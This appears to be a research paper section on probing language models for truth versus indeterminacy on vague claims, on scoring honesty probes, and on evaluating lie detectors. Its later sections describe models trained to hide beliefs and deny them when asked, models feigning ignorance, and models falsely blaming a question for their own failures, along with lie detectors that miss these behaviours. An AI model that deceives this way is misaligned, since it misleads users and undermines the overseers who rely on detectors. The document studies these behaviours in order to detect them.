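This test is compatible with all three theories of vagueness. An epistemicist would say that the missing height and the true cut-off are both unknown, but that only the height can be learned. On this view, the stipulation gives "tall" a new meaning with a known cut-off rather than revealing the true one. A supervaluationist would say that the stipulation leaves only one admissible sharpening, and a degree theorist would say that it replaces an intermediate degree of truth with 0 or 1. All three theories predict the same pattern, so the test can sort the items without assuming any of them, but it can't show which is right.

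The test needs a control with irrelevant text, because such text can also change a truth probe's score. *Truth-value judgment in language models* compared how much different opening sentences changed a probe's score for a later claim. On school science questions in Llama-2-7B, a logistic-regression probe trained without opening sentences shifted about as much after an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters as after a relevant sentence. Training the probe on claims that followed a relevant sentence reduced the effect of irrelevant text to a little over half that of relevant text.

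Each added sentence should therefore have an irrelevant counterpart of the same length and, where possible, a reversed one. For a man of 179 cm, a cut-off of 178 cm should raise the score and one of 182 cm should lower it. The position of the added sentence should also vary, because in Kamiński and colleagues' conversations, a turn's position alone predicted whether the user had supplied all the information, with an AUROC of 0.934.

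A model could pass the resolution test without having represented the claim as borderline beforehand, since it may infer what the stipulation implies only after processing it. We have to compare activations from before the stipulation to find out whether the model already represents the indeterminacy.

### Negation and conjunction

The "ignorance only" items in the crossed design also provide a baseline for the negation and conjunction tests. For these items, the scores for a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and a conjunction of two independent claims should score 0.25. If borderline items produce a much lower total, or a conjunction score well above 0.25, the model is treating them differently from missing facts. But this comparison is informative only if the probe works on statements containing "not" and "and".

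In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on ordinary facts. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities and chemical symbols, then applied them to the negated statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, and question Levinstein and Herrmann's view that the probing methods caused such failures.

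The choice of layer may be part of the explanation. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. According to Poulis and colleagues, a direction that reverses under negation still accounts for about a third of the truth-related variation at that layer, as much as the direction that doesn't reverse. The non-reversing direction becomes dominant in the middle layers. A later layer of the same model might have given better results.

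Bao and colleagues also tested compound statements in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on single statements scored an AUROC above 0.5 on both "and" and "or" statements, although they did worse on "or" for three of the topics. The paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, but that only means better than chance, and even a perfect AUROC is not enough for compound statements.

Suppose a probe ignores the connective and averages the scores of the two parts. It gives 1 to a compound of two truths, 0.5 to a truth and a falsehood, and 0 to two falsehoods. For "and", true compounds score 1 and false ones score 0.5 or 0. For "or", true compounds score 1 or 0.5 and false ones score 0. The AUROC is therefore perfect for each connective. This probe would also give 0.5 to a conjunction of two borderline claims, as the minimum rule predicts, without having any information about vagueness.

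The control therefore has to compare "and" with "or". With the same threshold, "Paris is in France and Denver is in Vietnam" must score low and "Paris is in France or Denver is in Vietnam" must score high. The probe must also give about 0.25 to the conjunction of two independent missing facts. Researchers can check whether its scores work as probabilities by using texts that state the odds. If a text says that three of ten raffle tickets win, "Martin's ticket wins" should score about 0.3.

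Negations need similar care. Ying and colleagues varied theirs so that probes couldn't rely on the word "not", for example by turning "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" into "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon". That works for training on clear facts, but those two sentences could both be false, so their scores needn't add up to 1. "Martin is tall" and "Martin is short" could also both be false. The negation test should therefore use sentences such as "It is not the case that Martin is tall".

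Asking for a label instead of a score would lose the distinction between ignorance and indeterminacy. *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) sets out the usual rule that if a claim is "unknown", so is its negation. A model that follows this rule would label both "Martin is tall" and its negation "unknown", whether his height is not given or is borderline.

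### What three hypotheses predict

A model might use the same internal signal for every kind of uncertainty. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question while its activation lay near an "uncertain direction". This suggests that a model's activations can reflect uncertainty that its answers don't show, but not whether the direction would also respond to borderline cases.

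Another possibility is that a supposed indeterminacy probe detects unfamiliar names, as may be happening with the "neither" class in Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's experiments. To test this, the experiment should use invented names, such as "Staakess" instead of "Martin", in half the items in every group. The third hypothesis is that the model has a separate signal for determinacy. Du and Hu argue that impossible questions, missing evidence and false premises shouldn't be merged into one category, although their results don't show how far the underlying signals overlap.

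The table shows how active each signal should be before the model reads any resolving sentence.

| Hypothesis | Neither problem | Ignorance only | Indeterminacy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general uncertainty signal | low | high | high | high |
| A familiarity signal | high only for invented names | high only for invented names | high only for invented names | high only for invented names |
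| A separate determinacy signal | low | low | high | high |

The comparison between "ignorance only" and "indeterminacy only" matters most. Researchers could train a probe to separate missing heights from known, clear ones, and then apply it to known heights that are borderline. A probe that detects general uncertainty should score the borderline heights like the missing ones. If it scores them like the clear ones, its signal is specific to missing facts.

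A model could have more than one of these signals, so finding a general one wouldn't rule out a determinacy signal. Researchers should therefore also train a probe to separate the two right-hand columns from the other two. They should do the same for the ambiguous and false-presupposition items, then test each probe on the other kinds of items. A probe that works only on vague items would suggest that the model represents borderline cases without a single category for indeterminacy.

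### Controls against wording, chance and selection

The simplest version of the items has two fixable flaws that would let a word-only classifier succeed easily. The sentence "Only one of the records is correct" appears only in ignorance items, and the figures 177 and 179 appear only in borderline cases.

For the records, the text can describe either their dates or their ink, and then identify the correct one by date or by ink. "The first record is from March and the second from May. The record from May is correct" gives the answer. Replacing the last sentence with "The record in black ink is correct" leaves the answer undetermined. Other items describe the ink, so that "black ink" gives the answer and "from May" doesn't. Each phrase then appears equally often in items that give the answer and items that don't, and only the combination of description and identifying phrase is informative.

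To control for the figures, researchers can add ten-year-old boys as a second group. A height of 178 cm is borderline tall for a man but clearly tall for a ten-year-old boy, while 145 cm is clearly not tall for a man but may be borderline for the boy. A classifier that adds up evidence from single words should then have an AUROC of about 0.5. People should rate the heights beforehand, because the borderline range for ten-year-olds used here is only a guess.

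Researchers should also retrain every probe on shuffled labels, which should reduce its AUROC to about 0.5, as it did in Kamiński and colleagues' study (0.47–0.52). They should choose the layer using only the training items, because if they tried dozens of layers on the test items, one could support their hypothesis by chance.

A probe trained on "tall", "old" and "expensive" should also be tested on a kind of vagueness that wasn't in its training data. *TRAVELER* (2025) lists vague quantifiers such as "many", nouns such as "mountain" and time expressions such as "recently". Kenneweg and colleagues cite a further distinction between relative adjectives such as "tall" and absolute ones such as "clean" and "straight". Absolute adjectives are less useful as a first test, because many people would say that a slightly bent rod is not straight, so a low determinacy score for the rod might be correct.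 "Mountain" and "recently" don't have this problem.

Finally, steering can show whether the model uses the signal. If researchers add the determinacy direction while the model answers a question about a man of 190 cm, it should start to respond that the answer depends on where we draw the line. If it responds that it doesn't know the man's height, the direction probably represents missing facts or general uncertainty. Researchers should compare these results with the effects of adding random directions of the same length.

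Steering results can easily mislead, as Du and Hu found. When they added their direction to Mistral-7B at the highest strength, it seemed to have an effect of 34 percentage points on questions about a passage, but this fell to 4 points once they excluded garbled replies. When they rechecked 37 apparent changes in the same model's replies about code, 10 had been scored too generously. People who don't know which direction produced each reply should therefore classify the replies, with garbled text as a separate category.

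### What would count as failure

Researchers should fix the criteria before they run the experiment. Kamiński and colleagues did this by committing their decision rules to version control, but they acknowledge that they kept the record themselves and that several runs began within minutes of the commit. Registration with an outside body would be more convincing.

The claim that a model has a separate determinacy signal should fail if any of the following happens:

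- The probe can't separate "indeterminacy only" from "ignorance only" on new items. An AUROC below 0.65, the cut-off Kamiński and colleagues used for poor transfer, would be a clear failure, and 0.8 seems a reasonable minimum for success.
- The word-only classifier does about as well as the probe.
- Invented names change the score about as much as borderline heights do.
- The probe works for "tall" but not for "mountain" or "recently".

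If steering with the direction has no more effect than steering with random directions, we have no evidence that the model uses the signal.

The other tests can fail independently. If the probe can't handle "and" and "not" for known facts, its scores for borderline compounds can't be used to evaluate theories of vagueness. The crossed design would be unaffected because it uses only simple claims. If placebo sentences move the score as much as real ones, the resolution test is uninformative for that probe.

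If linear probes failed to separate ignorance from indeterminacy, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't represent determinacy if the model also behaved the same way in both cases. For example, it might ask for Martin's exact height even when the text has already given it as 179 cm.

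## How should an honesty probe be scored on questions with no determinate answer?

Scoring a probe requires a target score for each test item, even if the probe separates ignorance from indeterminacy. For a borderline claim, the right target depends on the theory of vagueness, so switching theories can reverse the ranking of two probes.

### Two probes and three targets

Suppose we test two probes on a borderline claim ("The man of 178 cm is tall") and on a claim about a fact the model lacks ("The village post office opened before 1900"). Each probe also scores the negation of each claim. The penalty for a claim is the squared difference between score and target, summed over the claim and its negation.

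For the post office, the target is (1, 0) if the claim is true and (0, 1) if it is false. An epistemicist uses the same targets for the man, because they hold that "He is tall" is either true or false. If credence means probability of supertruth, the target for the man is (0, 0), and if it means expected degree of truth, the target is (0.5, 0.5).

Probe A outputs (0, 0) for the man and (0.5, 0.5) for the post office. Probe B outputs (0.5, 0.5) for both.

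| Penalty | Epistemicism | Supertruth | Degrees of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, borderline claim | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, unknown fact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **A, total** | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B, borderline claim | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, unknown fact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **B, total** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Probe A scores better on the supertruth view and probe B scores better on the other two, even though only A responds differently to the two items.

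The differences between the probes stay the same if we replace these targets with the credences that someone with the model's information should have on each theory. The reason to do so is that an honesty probe should arguably report what the model treats as true rather than what is true, and both probes get a penalty of 0.5 for the post office only because the model lacks the fact. The target for the post office is then (0.5, 0.5) on every theory, and the epistemicist's target for the man is also (0.5, 0.5). Probe A's totals become 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and Probe B's become 0, 0.5 and 0.

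These new targets still assume that the model follows the theory. If supervaluationism is correct but a model treats "He is tall" as half true, the score penalizes a probe that outputs (0.5, 0.5), even though that output describes the model accurately. Any score based on a single theory therefore partly measures whether the model follows that theory.

### Proper scoring rules

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters who want the lowest expected penalty should report their actual credence. For a forecaster with credence q who reports r, the expected penalty on one claim is

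q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on r, so the best report is r = q. Absolute error isn't proper. With a credence of 0.6, an honest report has an expected absolute error of 0.48, while a report of 1 has only 0.4. Researchers who selected probes by absolute error would favour exaggerated scores and lose the intermediate ones that matter here.

The same calculation works when a claim can have other truth values, as long as we represent them by numbers. If v is the truth value, then

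expected penalty = (r − average of v)² + variance of v

Under a proper scoring rule, a probe gets the best expected score by reporting a claim's expected truth value. On the supertruth view, that is the probability that the claim is supertrue, and on the degree view it is the expected degree of truth. The rule therefore discourages exaggeration on either view, but we have to assign a truth value to a borderline claim before we can apply it.

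### Accuracy arguments and bets

Philosophers often choose that number by asking how confident a fully informed person should be. Williams (2013), in *Probability and nonclassical logic*, calls this level of confidence the "cognitive load" of a truth status. The load is 1 for true and 0 for false. For a middle status, Williams considers 0 ("neither true nor false"), 0.5 ("half true") and 1 ("both true and false"). Bradley (2017), in *Nonclassical Probability and Convex Hulls*, also leaves the choice among these three open.

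Once we have chosen the loads, we can ask which credences are rational. In 1998 James Joyce argued that rational credences must obey the laws of probability because any others are "accuracy-dominated", meaning that some alternative is closer to the truth in every possible situation. *Gradational Accuracy and Nonclassical Semantics* (Williams 2012) extended the argument to many non-classical theories. To avoid domination, credences must be a weighted average of the possible assignments of truth values.

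We can check this with the credences (0, 0) for a claim and its negation:

- If the claim must be true or false, the possible assignments are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The credences (0, 0) have a penalty of 1 in both cases and (0.5, 0.5) a penalty of 0.5, so (0, 0) is dominated.
- If the claim may also be half true, we add the assignment (0.5, 0.5). There, (0, 0) has a penalty of 0.5 and (0.5, 0.5) has none, so (0, 0) is still dominated.
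- If the claim may instead have a truth-value gap with a load of 0, we add the assignment (0, 0). Nothing can be closer to that assignment than (0, 0) itself, so (0, 0) is no longer dominated.

On the supertruth view, someone who is certain that the man is borderline need consider only the truth-value assignment (0, 0), so every other pair of credences is dominated, including (0.5, 0.5).

We therefore can't use the accuracy argument to decide whether probe A or B is better, because its conclusion depends on the loads we put in. But it does show that some scores are defective on all three theories. Credences of (0.7, 0.6) add up to more than 1, which no weighted average of the assignments above can do. The pair (0.55, 0.45) is closer than (0.7, 0.6) to each of (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0). Only a subvaluationist, who allows both a claim and its negation to be true, could defend the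 original pair. A probe that outputs (0.7, 0.6) has probably mishandled negation, or else the model itself is incoherent.

Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, reaches a similar result by extending an argument of Lindley's. The extension covers only theories whose truth values are all 0 or 1, so it applies to supertruth but not to half-truths.

A parallel argument uses bets. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in a claim should be willing to buy or sell, for 30p, a bet that pays £1 if the claim is true. In this argument, the truth value of a borderline claim is the share of the £1 that the bet should pay. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that loses money whatever happens. Building on work by Jeff Paris, Williams explains that people can avoid Dutch books if and only if their credences are weighted averages of the possible truth values.

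A person with credences of (0, 0) would sell a bet on "He is tall" and a bet on "He is not tall" for nothing. The seller loses £1 if one bet pays out in full or if each pays 50p, and loses nothing if neither pays. If the bookmaker cancels bets on borderline claims and returns the stakes, no credence in those claims leads to a loss, so the argument no longer rules out any of them.

The accuracy and betting arguments can conflict. Williams describes a theory on which a fully informed person would half-believe a borderline claim, but a bet on it would pay nothing. A credence of 0.5 in "He is tall and not tall" could then be acceptable on accuracy grounds but lead to a sure betting loss. The conflict disappears if payouts match fully informed credences, but Williams doesn't say which of the two should determine the other.

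Tim Maudlin, whom Williams also discusses, thinks a truth-value gap gives no guidance about what to believe or assert. On that view, a borderline claim has no target value for the probe, so we cannot calculate a squared error for it.

### What a tester can do in practice

The simplest option is to leave out borderline and ambiguous items. This is reasonable when researchers want to know whether a probe can detect truth at all. But they then don't learn how the probe behaves on such items, even though people will use it on them. They also have to decide which items to leave out, and the boundary between clear and borderline cases is itself vague.

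Another option is to force every item into "true" or "false", but this rewards a probe for matching an arbitrary convention. A probe that outputs (0.5, 0.5) gets a penalty of 0.5 whichever label the tester picks. A probe that has learned the tester's cut-off for "tall" gets a penalty of 0, while one that has learned a different, equally reasonable cut-off gets a penalty of 2.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe two harms that forced labels can cause outside the laboratory. One is the loss of "residuals", the cases that fit no label well. Researchers who sort interview material by theme often keep such cases in a temporary "miscellaneous" group, because they may show that the categories need revision. Labels can also hide value judgments. Language models use incompatible definitions of "hate speech" when they moderate posts, and their verdicts don't reveal this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept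 that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful. Forcing one is harder to justify in a benchmark, because later researchers may treat its labels as facts.

A third class avoids arbitrary labels. The probe outputs probabilities for true, false and indeterminate, and we sum the squared errors over all three. For an unknown fact that happens to be true, the output (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a penalty of 0.5 and (0, 0, 1) a penalty of 2, so the score heavily penalizes mistaking ignorance for indeterminacy. But an epistemicist will say that the third label is never correct for a vague claim. Like Field's rule, the class also treats men of 175 and 181 cm alike. And as the experiment with invented names showed, a third class can measure something other than indeterminacy if its training examples share an irrelevant feature.

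Testers can also use the spread of human judgments as the target. In Alxatib and Pelletier's experiment, the students' answers about the 180 cm man would give a target of (0.46, 0.25). Probe A, which gives (0, 0), would then get a penalty of about 0.27, and probe B, which gives (0.5, 0.5), would get about 0.06. The advantages of this target are that it changes gradually with height and doesn't require anyone to choose a theory first.

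However, the spread has several possible sources. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that vague words leave room for permissible disagreement, because people can set their criteria and thresholds differently. With a word such as "intelligent", they may also disagree about which qualities count. On a hard factual question, ignorance could produce a similar spread, so the target would not distinguish ignorance from indeterminacy. The target would also change with the group of people surveyed. If a model uses "tall" a little more strictly than Canadian students do, a probe that reports this correctly will be penalized.

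The last option is to score determinacy and truth separately. The probe gives two numbers: d, the probability that the claim has a determinate answer, and t, the probability that it is true if it has one. The penalty is

(d − D)² + D × (t − T)²

D is 1 for a determinate claim and 0 for an indeterminate one. T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and is not scored when D is 0. This rule is proper because the expected penalty is lowest when both reported numbers match the forecaster's actual probabilities.

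For the post office, d = 1 and t = 0.5 give a penalty of 0.25. If the probe wrongly outputs d = 0, the penalty rises to 1.25. For the man of 178 cm, d = 0 gives no penalty, whatever t is. If probes A and B both also output d and got it right, they would tie, and the dispute between (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) would no longer affect the ranking. An epistemicist can accept the labels too, if D records only whether ordinary facts would settle the claim without a stipulated cut-off, which the resolution test checks.

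This method needs twice as many labels, and testers still have to exclude heights near the edge of the borderline range. It gives no rule for how t should change between 175 and 181 cm. The weight given to each part is arbitrary, so researchers should report the two penalties separately. Even so, this method seems the best option for an honesty probe, because someone who says "He is tall" can go wrong either by describing a man who is clearly not tall or by presenting a borderline case as a clear one.

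### When does a borderline assertion become a lie?

Most philosophical definitions of lying require the speaker to believe the statement is false. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, argues that this overlooks intermediate cases. For example, Mickey wants Daisy to go out with Donald and tells her Donald isn't bald. Mickey thinks that Donald is nearly bald and that the statement is therefore true only to degree 0.3. He seems to be lying, even though he doesn't believe the statement is completely false. Marsili calls this a "fuzzy lie" and distinguishes it from a lie about a precise matter on which the speaker is unsure.

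Marsili compares several alternative conditions. The table applies them to a speaker who knows that a man measures 178 cm, accepts one of the theories, and says "He is tall". The results are the same for "He is not tall".

| The speaker lies if they | Epistemicist | Supertruth | Degrees of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| believe the statement is false | no | no | no |
| believe the statement is not true | no | yes | yes |
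| do not believe the statement is true | yes | yes | yes |
| think the statement more likely false than true | no | no | no |

The condition in the second row comes from Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan. Marsili objects that it would make a statement a lie even if the speaker thought it 0.99 true. Moving the limit to 0.5 doesn't help much, because there is no good reason to treat 0.5 and 0.51 differently, and speakers can't perceive so small a difference in their own beliefs.

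Thomas Carson's condition, in the third row, also covers people who talk without knowing or caring whether they are right. In Marsili's example, a politician who doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for declares that LGBT rights are central to the party. That is irresponsible but doesn't seem to be a lie. Marsili favours the condition in the last row, under which neither answer about the man is a lie.

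The choice of condition determines what an honesty probe should flag. Under the condition in the third row, it should flag every guess and every one-sided answer to a borderline question, while under the one in the first or last row it should flag none of these. If Braun and Sider are right, hardly any English sentence would meet a standard of "never say anything untrue", so that standard would be useless.

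In most borderline cases, a "Yes" or "No" answer seems better described as misleading than as a lie. *Vagueness Without Ignorance* gives the example of someone who can see only that a glass is between 60% and 70% full. If a person who can't see the glass asks whether it is "pretty full", both "Yes" and "No" would give a wrong impression of the water level. Good replies include "It's around two-thirds full" and "Sort of". "I don't know" would also mislead, because it suggests that the speaker can't see the glass well. But if the question is whether the glass is at least 65% full, "I don't know" is the right reply.

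Some answers mislead for reasons unrelated to vagueness. If a glass contains a few drops of water, a bare "Yes" to "Is there water in the glass?" is misleading, but only "No" breaks the conventions of English. For the glass that is about two-thirds full, Dorr holds that either both "Yes" and "No" break the conventions or neither does. An honesty probe should therefore treat "He is tall" and "He is not tall" alike for a man in the middle of the borderline range, whatever that treatment is.

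The score should also depend on which replies the model was allowed to give. When a test accepts only "yes" or "no", a model can't say that a case is borderline, so its choice isn't evidence of dishonesty. When the model is free to explain and still gives a bare "yes", the answer is at least misleading. If it also insists that no reasonable person could disagree, it falsely claims that the question has a determinate answer. If the model internally treats the case as borderline, that claim is a lie by every condition in the table.

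### Blaming the question

The opposite error is to say that a question has no answer when the speaker simply doesn't know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of where a snake's tail begins. One can find the tail by following the rib cage, but people ask the question rhetorically, as if it had no definite answer. Anyone who wrongly calls a question indeterminate gives up an inquiry that could have succeeded. Mistaking an indeterminate question for an unanswered one is also harmful, since people can waste time on a question that no inquiry will settle.

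UA-Bench measures how often a model blames the question when its own ability is at fault, and the reverse. Ren and colleagues used it to test 18 models, asking each to identify which of the two was at fault. It contains over 3,500 questions from six datasets. The answerable ones are olympiad mathematics problems and factual questions that normally require a web search. The unanswerable ones are school mathematics problems with a missing condition and questions from SelfAware. If a question has an answer but a model fails to give it, the model is correct to declare the question beyond its abilities, so the labels differ from model to model.

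The F1 score for how well a model recognises its own limits is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of failed answerable questions that the model labels as beyond its abilities. Precision is recall divided by the sum of recall and the share of defective questions that the model labels the same way. If the model applies this label to 60% of the failed answerable questions and 15% of the defective ones, recall is 0.6, precision is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, and F1 is about 69 out of 100.

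In mathematics, this score fell from 84.8 for the standard version of Qwen3-235B to 0.0 for the version that reasons at length. Accuracy rose slightly, from 78.9% to 80.0%, so the drop didn't come from a loss of mathematical ability. The two versions were trained separately, so the training could be responsible instead of the reasoning itself.

The F1 for recognising defective questions also stayed almost the same, at 70.4 and, for the reasoning version, 68.1, but this is weak evidence that the reasoning version can tell defective questions from its own limits. A model that called every question it couldn't answer defective would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 on defective questions, which gives an F1 of 66.7. Its F1 for recognising its own limits would be 0. The reasoning version's scores, 68.1 and 0.0, are very close to these. Other mixtures of answers could produce the same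 scores, but the scores fit Ren and colleagues' explanation that such models tend to attribute their failures to the question.

The same baseline makes several other results less impressive. For example, Qwen3-8B scores 69.8 for recognising defective questions among factual ones, only about three points above what it would get by calling every question defective.

Reasoning at length doesn't always have this effect. In all five pairs of Qwen3 models, the reasoning version was worse at recognising its own limits in mathematics, but in three pairs it was better on factual questions. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 4.0 to 35.6 on factual questions. GPT-5 mini, which also reasons before answering, scored highest of all 18 models on mathematics, at 89.5.

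The models' explanations show how the errors arise. One question asks which phrase an editor removed from the Wikipedia page for "Dragon" on a leap day before 2008. The page's edit history contains a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question "vague" or "unverifiable". Models made the opposite error on a problem that gives Marissa's rate of making chocolates only relative to Ruiz's. No one can calculate their total, but models often blamed their own inability to find the missing values.

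Ren and colleagues describe the first error as inventing a flaw in the question to justify ignorance. That wording suggests a motive, which the outputs can't establish, since a model may sincerely mistake an obscure question for a vague one. A determinacy probe would help distinguish dishonesty from error. If the probe shows that the model treats the Wikipedia question as having a definite answer while it writes that nobody could answer it, the reply is dishonest. If the probe shows that the model treats the question as having no definite answer, the model is mistaken.

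UA-Bench alone can't settle such cases, partly because it labels every SelfAware question as defective, although some are about things people have not yet discovered. A model that says "I don't know" about an unsolved scientific problem would therefore lose points. The benchmark also excludes defective questions that are too hard for the model to recognise as defective.

The rewards used in training seem to affect these errors. Ren and colleagues trained two small models on 5,000 synthetic mathematics problems. A model scored 1 point for a correct answer or for correctly declaring that a problem had none, 0 for admitting that it couldn't solve a problem, and −1 for other errors. When a problem had an answer, admitting a limit therefore scored higher than wrongly calling the problem unanswerable. After training, Qwen3-8B's score for recognising its own limits in mathematics rose from 18.7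 to 60.8, with no loss of accuracy. It also rose from 35.6 to 54.1 on factual questions, which the training didn't include.

### What lie-detector evaluations select

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements that the model makes but believes are false. They therefore choose questions for which they can check both the answer and the model's belief. This is sensible, but it excludes almost all questions with no determinate answer.

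Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They started with trivia questions and had a language model remove any with wrong or non-unique answers. They then told the models to answer honestly or to lie, using 64 different prompts for each, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The first filter removes many ambiguous questions, and the second removes most questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

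In a harder test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. Some, for example, act on the belief that the user is a woman but deny it when asked. The hidden belief shows up in their written reasoning and in their French translations, where they choose feminine forms. On these models, three detectors that use activations or output probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models had been told to lie. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so guessing scores 0.5. A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible there.

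These trained models can test whether a detector distinguishes false claims of ignorance from true ones. For example, a model that says it has no information about the user's gender is feigning ignorance, but the same model is honest when it says it doesn't know the user's hair colour. None of the 13 models, however, was trained to claim falsely that a question has no answer.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models, which answered either as an ordinary assistant or in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. Every question needed an unambiguous yes-or-no answer. To check a model's "default belief", they sampled five answers from the ordinary assistant and discarded questions on which it disagreed with the facts.

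This check would also remove most borderline questions. If a model is equally likely to call a man tall or not tall, the chance that five answers all agree is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%. Requiring consistent answers therefore filters out questions on which the model has no settled view, whether the reason is ignorance or indeterminacy.

As a result, we don't know how often lie detectors raise false alarms on such questions. Suppose a detector flags any statement whose truth score is below 0.5. If its scores resemble probe A's, it will flag both "He is tall" and "He is not tall" as lies. If they resemble probe B's, both statements will score about 0.5, and small changes in wording will determine which one it flags. Borderline verdicts would be common in practice, since platforms already use language models to judge whether posts count as hate speech.

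Probes may also track something other than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight existing probes on items where truth conflicted with something that often accompanies it, such as how likely the model is to produce the response or whether the response follows instructions. Every probe failed at least one test. When a model's probability is split between two answers, neither is as likely as the answer to an easy question, so a probe that tracks likelihood might score both low. We could mistake this for the supertruth pattern.

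Researchers could fill the gap by adding two sets of items to these evaluations. In the first set, a man is 178 cm tall, and the model says either "He is tall" or "He is a borderline case". A good detector should not flag the second reply. In the second set, the man's height is either 165 or 190 cm, and the model says either "I can't tell from this" or "There is no fact about whether he is tall". The second of these replies is false. If the model answers precise questions about the text correctly, it has the information to recognise that the reply is false, but researchers would still need evidence that it does recognise this before calling the reply a lie.
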